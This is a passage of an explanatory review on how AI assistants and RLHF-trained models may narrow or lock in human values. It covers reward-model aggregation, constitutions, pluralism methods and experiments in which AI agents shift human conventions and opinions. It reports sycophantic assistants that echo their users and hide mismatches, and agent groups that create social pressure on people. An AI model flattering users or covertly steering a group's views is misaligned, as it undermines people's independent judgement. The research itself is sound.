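The exact numbers don't apply to values, however. The formulas assume that each writer departs from the common style in a different direction, which is possible when style has many features that can vary. On a single question like elderly care, people can only lean one way or the other, and many lean the same way. The model also counts all lost variety as a loss to those who value it, but a town loses nothing worth keeping when its last defender of slavery changes his mind.

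### An assistant for each person

Full personalization keeps every difference in the language model because each assistant ends up matching its user's style exactly and stops influencing them. For values, this would mean that people hear only their own views from their assistants. Tomašev and colleagues warn that sycophantic assistants could produce "localized echo chambers", so a town might exchange one large echo chamber for thousands of small ones. They don't test this, and the study they cite found that chatbots tend to agree with their users, not that people become isolated. But diversity alone wouldn't show that the town was doing well, since a personal assistant can also hold its user to past values when conditions change.

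Personal assistants may be less separate than they look, because their developers also train them toward a common set of standards. Tomašev and colleagues model this by letting a fixed set of developer's values, C, pull on each assistant's picture of its user with strength d:

M changes at the rate r(V − M) + d(C − M)

Take the two neighbourhoods whose best-fitting views are +1 and −1, put the developer's values at 0, and suppose that the neighbourhoods never have any contact. The first one settles at

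V₁ = e/(e + a·d/(r + d))

and the second at −V₁. With the default settings and d = 0.1, they end up at 0.5 and −0.5. With stronger assistants (a = 0.5), they end up at 0.17 and −0.17. Faster updating from users weakens the developer's pull, and if it stopped altogether the neighbourhoods would return to +1 and −1.

The assistants can also pull people together without any central values, by learning from each other. AI developers already train models on text that other models wrote (synthetic data), and AI agents increasingly exchange messages directly. Tomašev and colleagues add a term for this, with strength y:

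Mᵢ changes at the rate r(Vᵢ − Mᵢ) + y Σⱼ (Mⱼ − Mᵢ)

In one simulation, two users never met, but their assistants learned from each other. The assistants converged when they learned much faster from each other than from their users, and a lasting gap opened between each assistant and the person it was supposed to represent.

The users also move closer together. Suppose their best-fitting views are +1 and −1, and y = 0.1 with the other settings at their defaults. The assistants' pictures settle at 0.14 and −0.14, and the users at 0.43 and −0.43. As y grows, the users approach 0.33 and −0.33. Two neighbourhoods reached the same values at the default settings through direct contact, which these two users don't have.

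Users would at least have a chance to notice the mismatch, though sycophancy could hide much of it. Each assistant's picture is 0.29 away from its user, and at that distance the earlier reliance formula gives about 66% use.

The outcome is worse if experience doesn't correct the values in question (e = 0), because any amount of learning between the assistants then eventually brings both users to the middle. The difference between the users fades with a time constant of about 17 steps at y = 0.1 and about 105 steps at y = 0.01. Even if the assistants later stopped learning from each other, the loss of diversity would be permanent despite every user having a personal assistant, because neither experience nor the assistants would move the users back from the middle.

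Tomašev and colleagues give no estimate of y for real assistants. In their equation, one assistant directly copies another's picture of its user, which probably doesn't happen in practice. Synthetic data more likely affects the underlying models on which developers build many personal assistants. The effect would then be more like a shared influence on all those assistants, which no developer chose. Researchers could estimate the effect by giving separate assistants to two groups of users with opposing views, letting only some of those assistants train on each other's output, and comparing how far the users' views move.

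## How many people's values are combined in one model

Developers build many assistants on the same underlying model. They shape that model's values mainly by training it on many people's judgements of its answers and by writing down how it should behave. Both methods turn a wide range of views into one pattern of answers, which reaches everyone who uses those assistants.

### From comparisons to a score

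Suppose a developer wants its model to answer the question of who should care for a town's elderly. Answer A is that their children should, and answer B is that the town should. The developer shows both answers to 100 people, and 55 prefer A.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most common method, the developer first fits a reward model. This is a program that gives every answer a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how many people prefer one to the other:

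share preferring A = 1/(1 + exp(−gap))

A share of 55% gives a gap of ln(55/45) = 0.20. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. If the training works perfectly, the result is

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × exp(gap/penalty)

| Penalty | Gives A, if it started at 50% | Gives A, if it started at 20% |
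|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 65% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

With a weak penalty, a narrow majority among the raters becomes near-unanimity in the answers. With no penalty, B disappears. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". It doesn't require any error in the scores. In their example, the reward model knows that exactly 51% prefer one answer, and the language model still learns to give that answer every time. (Their β is the penalty, while some other papers use β for its inverse.)

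The last column shows that a penalty of 1 reproduces the raters' split only if the model started at even odds. If the model started with a 20% chance of giving A, it still mostly gives B, although most raters prefer A. A strong penalty therefore preserves what the model tended to say before anyone rated it, while a weak one removes the minority's preferred answer.

Always giving the majority's answer makes sense if the question has a correct answer and the raters who disagree are just making mistakes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard training treats disagreement this way, as noise around a shared judgement. This works well where people mostly agree. But on what children owe their parents, the 45 people who chose B probably weren't making a mistake.

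The group of raters may also be small. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists an earlier public dataset in which 115 people made all 169,352 comparisons.

Retraining can then let the model's exaggeration enlarge the real majority. Suppose that in each round, 5% of the people who hear the answer they disagree with switch sides, and the developer then trains a new model on the new split, again starting from even odds. At a penalty of 1, support for A stays at 55%, because equal numbers switch in each direction. At a penalty of 0.1, support reaches 72% after ten rounds, compared with 73% if the model had always said A. The 5% is an invented figure, and the persuasion experiments suggest that many of the people who switched would switch back.

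### When there are more than two answers

When there are two answers, the majority's choice scores higher, but when there are three or more, the highest score may go to a compromise that fewer people would pick as their first choice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this kind of training ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to the logician Ernst Zermelo.

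Suppose the town has a third option, a day centre, which lets families and the town share the work. Of the 100 people, 55 rank care by the children first, the day centre second and the care home last. The other 45 rank the day centre first, the care home second and care by the children last.

| Answer | Preferred to care by children | Preferred to day centre | Preferred to care home | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
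| Care by children | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Day centre | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Care home | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The day centre gets the highest score, although 55 people would rather have the children do it. This may well be the best outcome, since nobody ranks the day centre last. But Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that Borda counting favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some love and others hate.

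The scores also depend on which answers the developer includes. Language models tend to write the same answer many times in slightly different words. If the list contains nine versions of the day-centre answer, and people are indifferent between them, each version is compared mostly with its own copies. Each version's average falls to 54.5%, and care by the children takes first place with 55%, even though nobody in the town has changed their mind.

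According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce each set of judgements to a majority vote before fitting the scores, which can change the winner. The answers are then ranked by the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each one wins. Care by the children wins both of its contests, so it now beats the day centre. In the two-answer case, A would win every comparison in the data, and the score gap would grow without limit. The model would then stop giving the minority's answer, even at a penalty of 1.

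Comparisons also reveal little about how much people care. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that they don't contain enough information to maximize the average satisfaction of people with different preferences, even if people choose exactly as the scoring formula assumes. The formula assumes that people choose less consistently when they care less, so their inconsistency gives some information about how much they care. But if 55 people strongly prefer A and 45 prefer B ten times as strongly, almost everyone chooses consistently, and the result is still about 55 to 45.

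Researchers have proposed other ways to combine preferences, but a better rule for choosing one answer doesn't necessarily protect the minority. Nash learning skips the scores and trains the model directly on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning has the best possible guarantees for average satisfaction. *Distortion of AI Alignment* shows that, without a penalty, it matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries. If a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, that rule always picks it, so in this town the model would always say that the children should provide care.

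At the other extreme, a developer could pick one person at random for each reply and give that person's favourite answer. Voting theorists call this random dictatorship. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a rule under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. Random dictatorship would give A to 55% of the people who ask. This protects the minority view, but the advice each person gets may have nothing to do with their own values.

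### Values the developer writes down

Developers also train models to follow a written set of principles, often called a constitution. Halpern and colleagues argue that the same problem then arises with the principles, because someone still has to combine different people's principles and decide what happens when two principles conflict.

In the equations of Tomašev and colleagues, a constitution is the fixed point C that, at 0 and with a strength of d = 0.1, drew the two neighbourhoods to 0.5 and −0.5 without any contact. They also combine this pull with social influence. The first neighbourhood then settles at

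V₁ = e/(e + a·d/(r + d) + 2s)

which is 0.25 at the default settings.

In that calculation, the constitution is halfway between the neighbourhoods. If C is 0.8 instead and the neighbourhoods have no contact, they settle at 0.9 and −0.1, and the town's average moves from 0 to 0.4. Contact between the neighbourhoods wouldn't undo this shift, because mutual influence between people doesn't change their average.

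A constitution can also make a temporary misfit last. Without one, Carla eventually reached 4 after the shock, however strong her assistant was. If the developer's values are at 10, a constitution makes her stop at 7 and stay there unless the constitution changes.

The effect is stronger for values that experience doesn't correct (e = 0), because everyone ends up at exactly C even if the constitution pulls only weakly. With the other settings at their defaults, the time constant is about 26 steps at d = 0.1 and about 205 at d = 0.01. If the developer later withdrew the constitution, people's values would stay where they were at that point.

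These equations assume that a constitution takes a position on every question. A real one might require the model to stay neutral on elderly care, in which case there may be no single C. Tomašev and colleagues suggest constitutions whose principles vary with the context, or that only penalize behaviour outside a boundary. If both neighbourhoods' views lie within the boundary, the model doesn't pull either neighbourhood towards a different view. But someone still has to choose the boundary, and a model instructed to be neutral may favour one side anyway.

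### How uniform the answers are

We know mathematically that training can erase minority views, but not how much it has done so in real models. Zhang and colleagues compared models with people directly. The polling company YouGov recruited a representative sample of 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel, and picked one of four replies to each.

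Language models generated the replies. For each request, the researchers selected three by hand that differed in values, mainly along two axes from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put individual autonomy first. Two of the selected replies sat at opposite ends of one axis, and the third was balanced. The fourth reply was a language model's default answer.

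People's preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people had preferences in the region the models' answers covered. The models leaned this way less in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved toward traditional and survival values.

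The other 59% did not necessarily dislike the models' answers. Many people had nearly balanced preferences, and people chose from a set of answers designed to bring out differences, while the models wrote freely. Also, an AI judge placed the models' answers on the two lines, and it was 80% to 91% accurate on replies that people had labelled. Still, it is striking that 21 models from different developers ended up in the same corner.

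The study doesn't show that human feedback put them there, since they could also come from the text that models first learn from. The review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that learning to predict the next word already favours common phrasings and dominant viewpoints, and that RLHF narrows the range of expression further. To separate the causes, researchers could run the same test on each model before and after its training on feedback.

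**Claims about the world.** Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 systems about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 different wordings for each. They broke the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. Their measure of diversity is

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. Four equally common claims give a diversity of 4. If one of them makes up 97% of the total and the other three 1% each, diversity is only about 1.2.

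GPT-5, the most diverse system tested, averaged 2,621, while the top web pages from a Google search averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied, but on these figures it is about 16% less varied.

The study compares everything on up to 40 web pages with everything a model says in reply to 200 prompts. Someone who reads only the first search result may see less variety than someone who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes. Diversity rose over the three years of models tested, in every family except Qwen. Letting a model draw on web pages raised average diversity from about 940 to 1,600. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, which the researchers think may be because larger models memorize more.

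The models also repeated some groups' knowledge more than others'. For topics from five of eight countries, their claims matched the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language Wikipedia. The models answered in English, so the result could differ for someone who asks in Portuguese.

Few of these claims express values, and variety in claims is only good if the extra claims are true. But *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found a similar narrowing on questions known to have many valid answers, where leading models often returned to a few standard ones.

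**Existing policies.** University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study by Seth Wynes and colleagues that bears more directly on lock-in. They asked chatbots about policies that involved a trade-off, such as pausing wind turbines while birds migrate. Sometimes the question was whether to adopt a new policy, and sometimes it was whether to keep an existing one. The chatbots backed existing policies 70% of the time and new ones 34% of the time.

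ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) tested six chatbots on 24 scenarios, varying the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and collected 28,800 answers. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, so switching chatbots wouldn't change the answers much. Two newer models showed the same pattern. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear lean toward the status quo.

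If this extends to elderly care, a town that relies on families and a town with a care home would both be advised to keep their current arrangements. The towns would stay different, and both would find it harder to change. Some caution of this kind is sensible, because changing a policy has downsides and people may have had good reasons for adopting it. Wynes says such caution might be very good in medicine. People are cautious in the same way, but PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes another study in which models' answers to moral dilemmas favoured inaction more than people's did.

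**People's own writing.** A study in *Nature Human Behaviour* analyzed more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers and political speeches. According to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), variety in writing style dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, though the overall meaning of the texts did not change. The complexity of the language continued to fall as AI use grew. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues' *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), an earlier paper from the same university, seems to be a preprint of this study.

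This is some evidence against the idea that AI is already making people think alike. If millions of people were adopting one model's opinions, we might expect the content of their writing to converge too. But a measure of overall meaning, like the measure of diversity in the ChatGPT conversations, could miss a change in people's values if they keep writing about the same subjects. The study also compared different periods, so other changes since ChatGPT appeared may have contributed to the result.

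The loss of style may matter in itself. After AI edited people's writing, the researchers could predict the writers' personal traits less accurately. Readers might also find it harder to tell that the neighbours who disagree with them are different sorts of people with different reasons.

### Showing several views

Researchers who want models to reflect a wider range of values have mostly followed a classification by Sorensen and colleagues (2024). Its first type is Overton pluralism, in which the model presents the range of reasonable answers to a question instead of choosing one. Asked about elderly care, such a model would present the case for family care, care homes and day centres.

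Models can, to some extent, give answers that reflect a wider range of values without retraining. Zhang and colleagues first sampled four separate answers to each everyday request. On average, the four included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and one with survival values 30% of the time. When they instead asked for four answers at once that represented "diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%, though two in five sets still had no traditional answer. Making the model's word choices more random didn't reliably help.

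A model can present opposing views evenly and still favor one when it gives advice. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. The researchers first made each model choose a side. All six could argue either side almost equally well when told to. But when a user presented the question as a real decision and said which way they were leaning, each model shifted toward the side the model had chosen, though by very different amounts. So a developer can't check for pluralism just by asking a model to write both arguments.

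Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable, and a model that includes too many will make settled facts look disputed. Balanced answers may not preserve diversity either. If people move their views toward whatever they read, an answer halfway between Ana's view and Carla's pulls them both toward the middle. But a balanced answer does keep the minority's arguments where people can find them if conditions change.

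### Steering to a community's view

Steerable pluralism means a model can take on a particular perspective when asked. Each neighbourhood could then have an assistant that reflects its own values.

Simply telling a model which group to speak for works poorly. A review by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani describes studies in which models asked for a group's view missed the range of opinion within the group, gave only the average opinion, or repeated outsiders' stereotypes. A model asked to speak for "a traditional neighbourhood" might leave out all the residents who want a care home.

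Training on people's preferences can do better, but only if raters choose between answers that express different values. Zhang and colleagues tried to steer two Llama models toward each end of the two value lines. When they used ordinary candidate answers, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models did little better than chance when a judge compared them with the originals. The candidates were so alike that the model learned almost nothing from which one was picked as more traditional. When the candidates came from a single model that had been asked for diverse values, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the comparisons.

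An AI judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so this experiment shows that steering is possible but not that real communities would feel well represented. To help address that gap, Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. They paid raters $28 to $90 an hour, which gives an idea of what it would cost to collect such data for every neighbourhood.

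A deeper problem is that people also disagree within communities. If most of Carla's neighbours want a care home and she doesn't, an assistant steered to their view would represent her no better than the shared one did.

### Matching the spread of opinion

Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as people in the population hold it. If 55% of the population prefers answer A, the model gives A 55% of the time.

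To train for this, Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty for leaving the starting behaviour with a reward for varied answers, equal to the negative logarithm of each answer's probability. The best strategy is then to give each answer with a probability proportional to exp(score). In the example, the model answers A 55% of the time whatever its starting behaviour, which removes the problem in the last column of the first table.

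They tested a version adapted to ordinary text on two models that are tiny by current standards, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. The gap between the models' answers and the preferences in the reward model shrank by 41% and 29% compared with standard RLHF, so the match was much better but still far from exact. The method matches the preferences in the reward model, so if the raters didn't represent the town, it reproduces the raters' mix of preferences rather than the town's.

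The bigger difficulty is that a random answer may be of little use to the person asking. Ben might hear on Monday that his children should look after him and on Tuesday that the town should. Matching suits tasks where the answers go to many people or stand for a population, such as simulating a survey. It also reproduces every view in proportion, including views a developer would have good reason to leave out. And if the town's opinions change while the model keeps last year's proportions, it pulls the town back toward its old opinions, much as an outdated personal assistant does with its user.

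### Constitutions written with public input

A developer can also let the public help write the principles. Tomašev and colleagues describe Collective Constitutional AI, in which Huang and colleagues (2024) drew up a constitution through public deliberation and trained a model on it. The model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard benchmarks, including mathematics.

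Even if a public constitution reduces bias, it doesn't necessarily increase diversity, because it is still a single document for everyone. Its writers also have to combine their principles by some rule, which can favour a majority or a bland compromise. In the equations of Tomašev and colleagues, public input moves the point C but doesn't remove the pull towards it.

Suppose three quarters of the town lives in the first neighbourhood, where the best-fitting view is +1, and the rest lives in the second, where it is −1. A public constitution might then be set at the town's average, 0.5. The last column of the table shows what happens if nobody rewrites the constitution after most young people leave the first neighbourhood too, making −1 the best-fitting view everywhere. The settings are the defaults with d = 0.1, and the neighbourhoods have no contact.

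| Constitution | Views at first | Views after conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 and −1.00 | −1.00 and −1.00 |
| The developer's, at 0.8 | 0.90 and −0.10 | −0.10 and −0.10 |
| The public's, at 0.5 | 0.75 and −0.25 | −0.25 and −0.25 |
| One for each neighbourhood, at 1 and −1 | 1.00 and −1.00 | 0.00 and −1.00 |

Separate constitutions preserve the neighbourhoods' differences, but the first neighbourhood gets stuck halfway through adapting when its conditions change. The public constitution does better for the second neighbourhood than this developer's does. Both adapt further after the change, but neither lets the town adapt fully.

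The town could hold another consultation, but the old constitution would already have influenced the people taking part. Their average view is −0.25, so that becomes the new C, and their views move to about −0.63. A third constitution moves them to about −0.81. Each consultation halves the remaining distance to −1, so the town's views approach −1 if it keeps holding consultations.

That works only because experience keeps pulling people toward the new conditions. If experience doesn't correct the value at all, everyone will have moved to C by the next consultation and will write the same constitution again.

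## AI agents as members of human groups

Besides advising people, editing their writing and helping them reach agreement, AI can take part in a group as an ordinary member. Some accounts on the town's forum might belong to AI agents, here meaning language models that read other members' posts and write their own. Residents may not know which ones. If enough agents talk about elderly care in the same way, they could change what seems normal in the town without arguing with anybody.

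Most experiments on this concern conventions rather than values, because a group can form a convention in an hour or so.

### Forty rounds of describing a shape

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and AI agents together in groups of 24. Everyone saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired members at random, and each member described the figure in one English sentence. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. The people came from universities in China and earned more for higher scores. They knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents, if any, were in their group.

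In the table, agreement is the average similarity between any two members' final descriptions. Movement is how much closer a member's description came to the other side's average starting description.

| Agents | Members | Agreement | Pairs with one person and one agent | Who moved further toward the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 people | 0.70 | 0% | – |
| 12.5% | 21 people, 3 agents | 0.75 | 23% | Agents, but not significantly |
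| 33.3% | 16 people, 8 agents | 0.53 | 46% | People |
| 50% | 12 people, 12 agents | 0.59 | 52% | People |
| 75% | 6 people, 18 agents | 0.73 | 39% | People |

A few agents seemed to help the group agree, while larger numbers seemed to hinder agreement until agents were a clear majority. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because if people and agents settle on different descriptions, average agreement will be lowest when mixed pairs are most common. In the 75% group, more than half of all pairs consisted of two agents and only 5% of two people, so the high score there mostly reflects agreement among agents. The last column is better evidence of influence. With three agents in the group, the agents moved 0.82 closer to the people's starting point and the people moved 0.58 closer to the agents'. When agents made up 33.3% or more of the group, people moved significantly further than agents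 did.

Chen and colleagues also traced the origins of the final descriptions. For each word still in use at the end, they compared how often agents and people had used it in the first three rounds after it appeared, adjusting for the number of each. A score of 50% means that agents contributed in proportion to their numbers. When agents made up 33.3% of the group, the score was 60.7%. The paper describes this as agents contributing 60.7% of the final words, but without the adjustment their share would be about 44%, which is still more than their third of the group.

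They scored concepts in the same way, after grouping descriptions with similar meanings. When agents made up 33.3% of the group, their concept score was roughly 36%, only about 0.6 times their word score, so they had less influence on the group's concepts than on its words. At 50%, the concept score was 1.24 times the word score. At 75%, it reached 100%, which means that only agents had used the surviving concepts in their first rounds.

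The content of the descriptions also changed. The group with three agents described a rabbit sitting down, while the group with 18 described triangles and squares. The average score for how much descriptions compared the figure to something in the real world fell from 0.80 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. People in the 75% group also reported agreeing less with the final description, even though they had moved toward it.

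Each share of agents was tested in only one group. The significance tests treat the group's members as independent, but they had been copying each other for 40 rounds. A group that happened to settle on a rabbit early could produce many similar results by chance. The exact percentages at which the pattern changes are therefore very uncertain.

### Why people moved toward the agents

The agents' first descriptions were much more alike than people's because the agents were all copies of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The agents also changed less, taking up less of their partners' wording in the first 20 rounds than people did. A person in a group with many agents would therefore keep hearing similar sentences from different partners, while the other people were still trying out different wording.

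To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues ran three more groups with 33.3% agents. In one, they told the agents to keep their descriptions stable. Agreement fell by another 9.6%, while the ratio of the agents' concept score to their word score rose from 0.60 to 1.30. In a second, they told the agents to imitate their partners, which lowered the ratio to 0.34 and left agreement about the same.

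The higher ratio for stubborn agents could reflect their own repetition rather than greater influence on people. The measure counts any concept that appears in each of the last five rounds, and eight agents repeating themselves could meet that condition even if no person copied them. The fall in agreement suggests that this may be partly what happened.

The third group used a smaller model from the same family, with 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion. Agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.73, and the ratio fell to 0.46. Chen and colleagues think people converged among themselves because the weaker model couldn't keep its descriptions consistent. Since nearly half the pairs in this group were mixed, the weaker agents probably ended up close to the people too. Both models are old, and newer ones could be more consistent, but they may also be better at inferring what their partners want.

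In a questionnaire afterwards, people were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. This might be partly because they guessed that descriptions they disliked came from an AI. The difference reversed in the 75% group, but that group had only six people.

### How a committed minority takes over

Eight stubborn members make up a third of a group of 24, but in an earlier experiment a smaller share was enough to overturn a convention completely. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) had 194 people in ten online groups choose names for a pictured face. As in the tangram game, people met in random pairs, but they gained money if both entered the same name and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added a committed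 minority of people who had agreed to always use the same alternative name.

In the five groups where the committed minority was below 25%, on average only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it was between 25% and 31%, most of the others switched. In one comparison, the group where the minority succeeded had only one more committed person than the group where it failed.

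The jump comes from how people choose. Suppose everyone remembers the names that their last 12 partners used, picks the more common one, and tosses a coin if they tie. If 25% of the group always uses the new name and everybody else uses the old one, each of the others has a 3.4% chance of picking the new name. Once 3.4% of the others have switched, about 27.6% of partners use the new name, and the chance rises to 5.4%. This continues until everyone has switched.

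| Committed minority | Others using the new name in the end |
|---|---|
| 20% | Under 2% |
| 24% | About 7% |
| 25% | All |

The threshold in this calculation is 24.2%, and Centola and colleagues found 24.3% in their simulations of large populations. Shorter memories lower the threshold, because a few chance meetings with the minority are then enough to change someone's choice. Population size hardly affects it.

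This is very different from repeated averaging. In DeGroot's model, an assistant that never changed its answer eventually won even though Ben gave it only 1% of his attention. Here, a minority just below the threshold achieves almost nothing, and one just above it wins completely. People are choosing between two names and can't move a little way toward the new one. That may also be why the stubborn agents in the tangram game didn't simply take over, since people there could earn something for a partly similar sentence. (Tipping also matters for reversing lock-in, because a second minority could tip the group back.)

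Centola and colleagues say that 25% isn't a universal figure. Their participants had no reason to prefer the old name except that others used it, whereas people in real life can be emotionally committed to what they already do. When the researchers gave simulated people a bias toward the established name, the minority needed to be only slightly larger to change it. But a modest bias in a naming game may be a poor model of Carla's view of what children owe their parents.

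### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar naming game without human players. Each population consisted of 24 or more copies of one model, which chose letters as names and saw only their own last five rounds. The copies were rewarded for matching but weren't told about a wider group. With each of the four models tested, the population still settled on a shared name, in three cases within about 15 rounds per agent.

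Groups settled on some names much more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference. Given a choice between Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 picked each about half the time in their first round, but by the third, 56% picked M. The shift came from how the agents reacted to failure. An agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85% of the time. One that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Agents therefore met M more often in later rounds, which gave them more reason to use it.

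A developer who tested one copy at a time wouldn't find this bias. For example, if residents' assistants negotiated a rota for visiting elderly neighbours, they might favour one arrangement even though each assistant looked neutral on its own. The experiment shows this bias only for letters, and the effect could be weaker where a model has reasons to choose one option over another.

Committed minorities could also tip these populations, but the share of committed agents needed ranged from 2% in Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, a majority, in Llama 2. Names that tended to win from the start were harder to dislodge. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker name even without committed agents. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the large differences between them suggest that thresholds would differ again in current models. Those differences also make language models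 a poor guide to when a group of people would tip.

### Networks, memory and movement

In all of these games, anyone could meet anyone, whereas real people mostly deal with the same neighbours and colleagues. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated the effect of this difference. Each ordinary person in their model adopts whichever convention was more common among their neighbours over the current step and a number of past steps. Members of the committed minority never change convention, but they can move by swapping places with a neighbour.

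The table gives the size of the minority needed for half the population to be following the new convention after 200 steps. In the small-world networks, most links are local and a few reach further away.

| Network | Minority stays put | Each moves in 10% of steps | Each moves in 25% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 4 neighbours | 35% | 12% | 11% |
| Grid, 8 neighbours | 32% | 15% | 15% |
| Small world, about 4 links each | 28% | 12% | 10% |
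| Small world, about 8 links each | 32% | 16% | 17% |

A minority whose members stay in place converts people who have several of them as neighbours, but then often stops gaining converts. If its members move, they reach new people, while some of those they have already converted keep using the new convention. Shymanski and colleagues write that even slight movement cuts the size of the minority required by an order of magnitude. In these runs it fell by half to two thirds, although longer runs lower it further. A moving minority has to be larger when people have more neighbours, because each person also sees more people following the old convention.

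Longer memory raises the threshold, but by less and less as memory grows. More time lowers it, and in many settings even a small moving minority eventually won. In those settings, the minority's size mostly affected how quickly it won. In the equation the researchers fitted to their runs, doubling the minority's size cuts the time to full adoption to about a third.

AI agents could resemble this moving minority more than human campaigners do, since the same model can join many separate groups and repeat the same message indefinitely. But the simulated residents have no values, and nobody punishes them for breaking with the majority or asks whether the new convention is legitimate. Shymanski and colleagues deliberately leave these factors out, and say their results concern conventions rather than the full range of social norms. If the residents had values, some might never switch, whatever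 their neighbours did.

### Several agents that agree

Two experiments come closer to studying values by having people discuss social questions with several agents at once. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five agents. The agents took the participant's side on one issue and the opposite side on the other. The arguments were the same in every condition, so only the number of agents presenting them differed.

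People who faced several agents felt more pressure to agree and moved further toward the agents' position than those who faced one. When the agents agreed with them, people's views became more extreme. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and more people in the five-agent condition rejected the arguments and moved away from the agents' position.

Someone who treats three agents built on one model as independent sources is double counting, as in the feedback loop of Qiu and colleagues, although no retraining is involved. The agents' influence might also be social, since participants described wanting to belong to the group.

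Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, compared questions of fact with normative questions, such as which policy someone prefers. Each of 127 people in the UK and US discussed one question of each kind in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. For some participants, all three agents disagreed throughout. For others, one agent disagreed and two agreed. For a third group, the two agents that agreed at first changed sides one after the other.

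On the factual question, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them. On the normative question, the differences between the versions were smaller and less consistent. In Lee and Lee's statistical model, opinions also moved about 7 points less (on a 100-point scale) on normative questions than on factual ones. Lee and Lee suggest that people rely more on others when judging what is true than when saying what they prefer. That is mildly reassuring about values, but we can't tell from a half-hour session what would happen if the same agents were in someone's group chat for a year.

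How the agents came to agree also mattered. On the factual question, people who watched the supporters change sides ended up more confident than those who faced one steady dissenter. Lee and Lee think growing agreement can feel like growing evidence, even when nobody has added any. But when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordinated pressure and held on to their view more firmly.

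### When following the group costs something

Carla gives up nothing by calling a shape a rabbit or a set of triangles, but she would give up a great deal by moving her mother into her house, and might also do so by voting for a tax to fund a care home. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, used a public goods game, in which players must give up some of their own payoff to cooperate.

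Three people and a simple programmed bot played a ten-round game. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. Players got back only 0.375 tokens for each token they put in themselves, but if everyone put in all 100, each player finished the round with 150. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was human.

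The label made almost no difference. The 236 participants gave 0.4 tokens less on average in the groups with a supposed AI, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 5 tokens. In both kinds of group, contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell by about 10. People gave more if the others had given more in the previous round. Participants also had much the same views about which contributions were socially acceptable, whichever label they saw.

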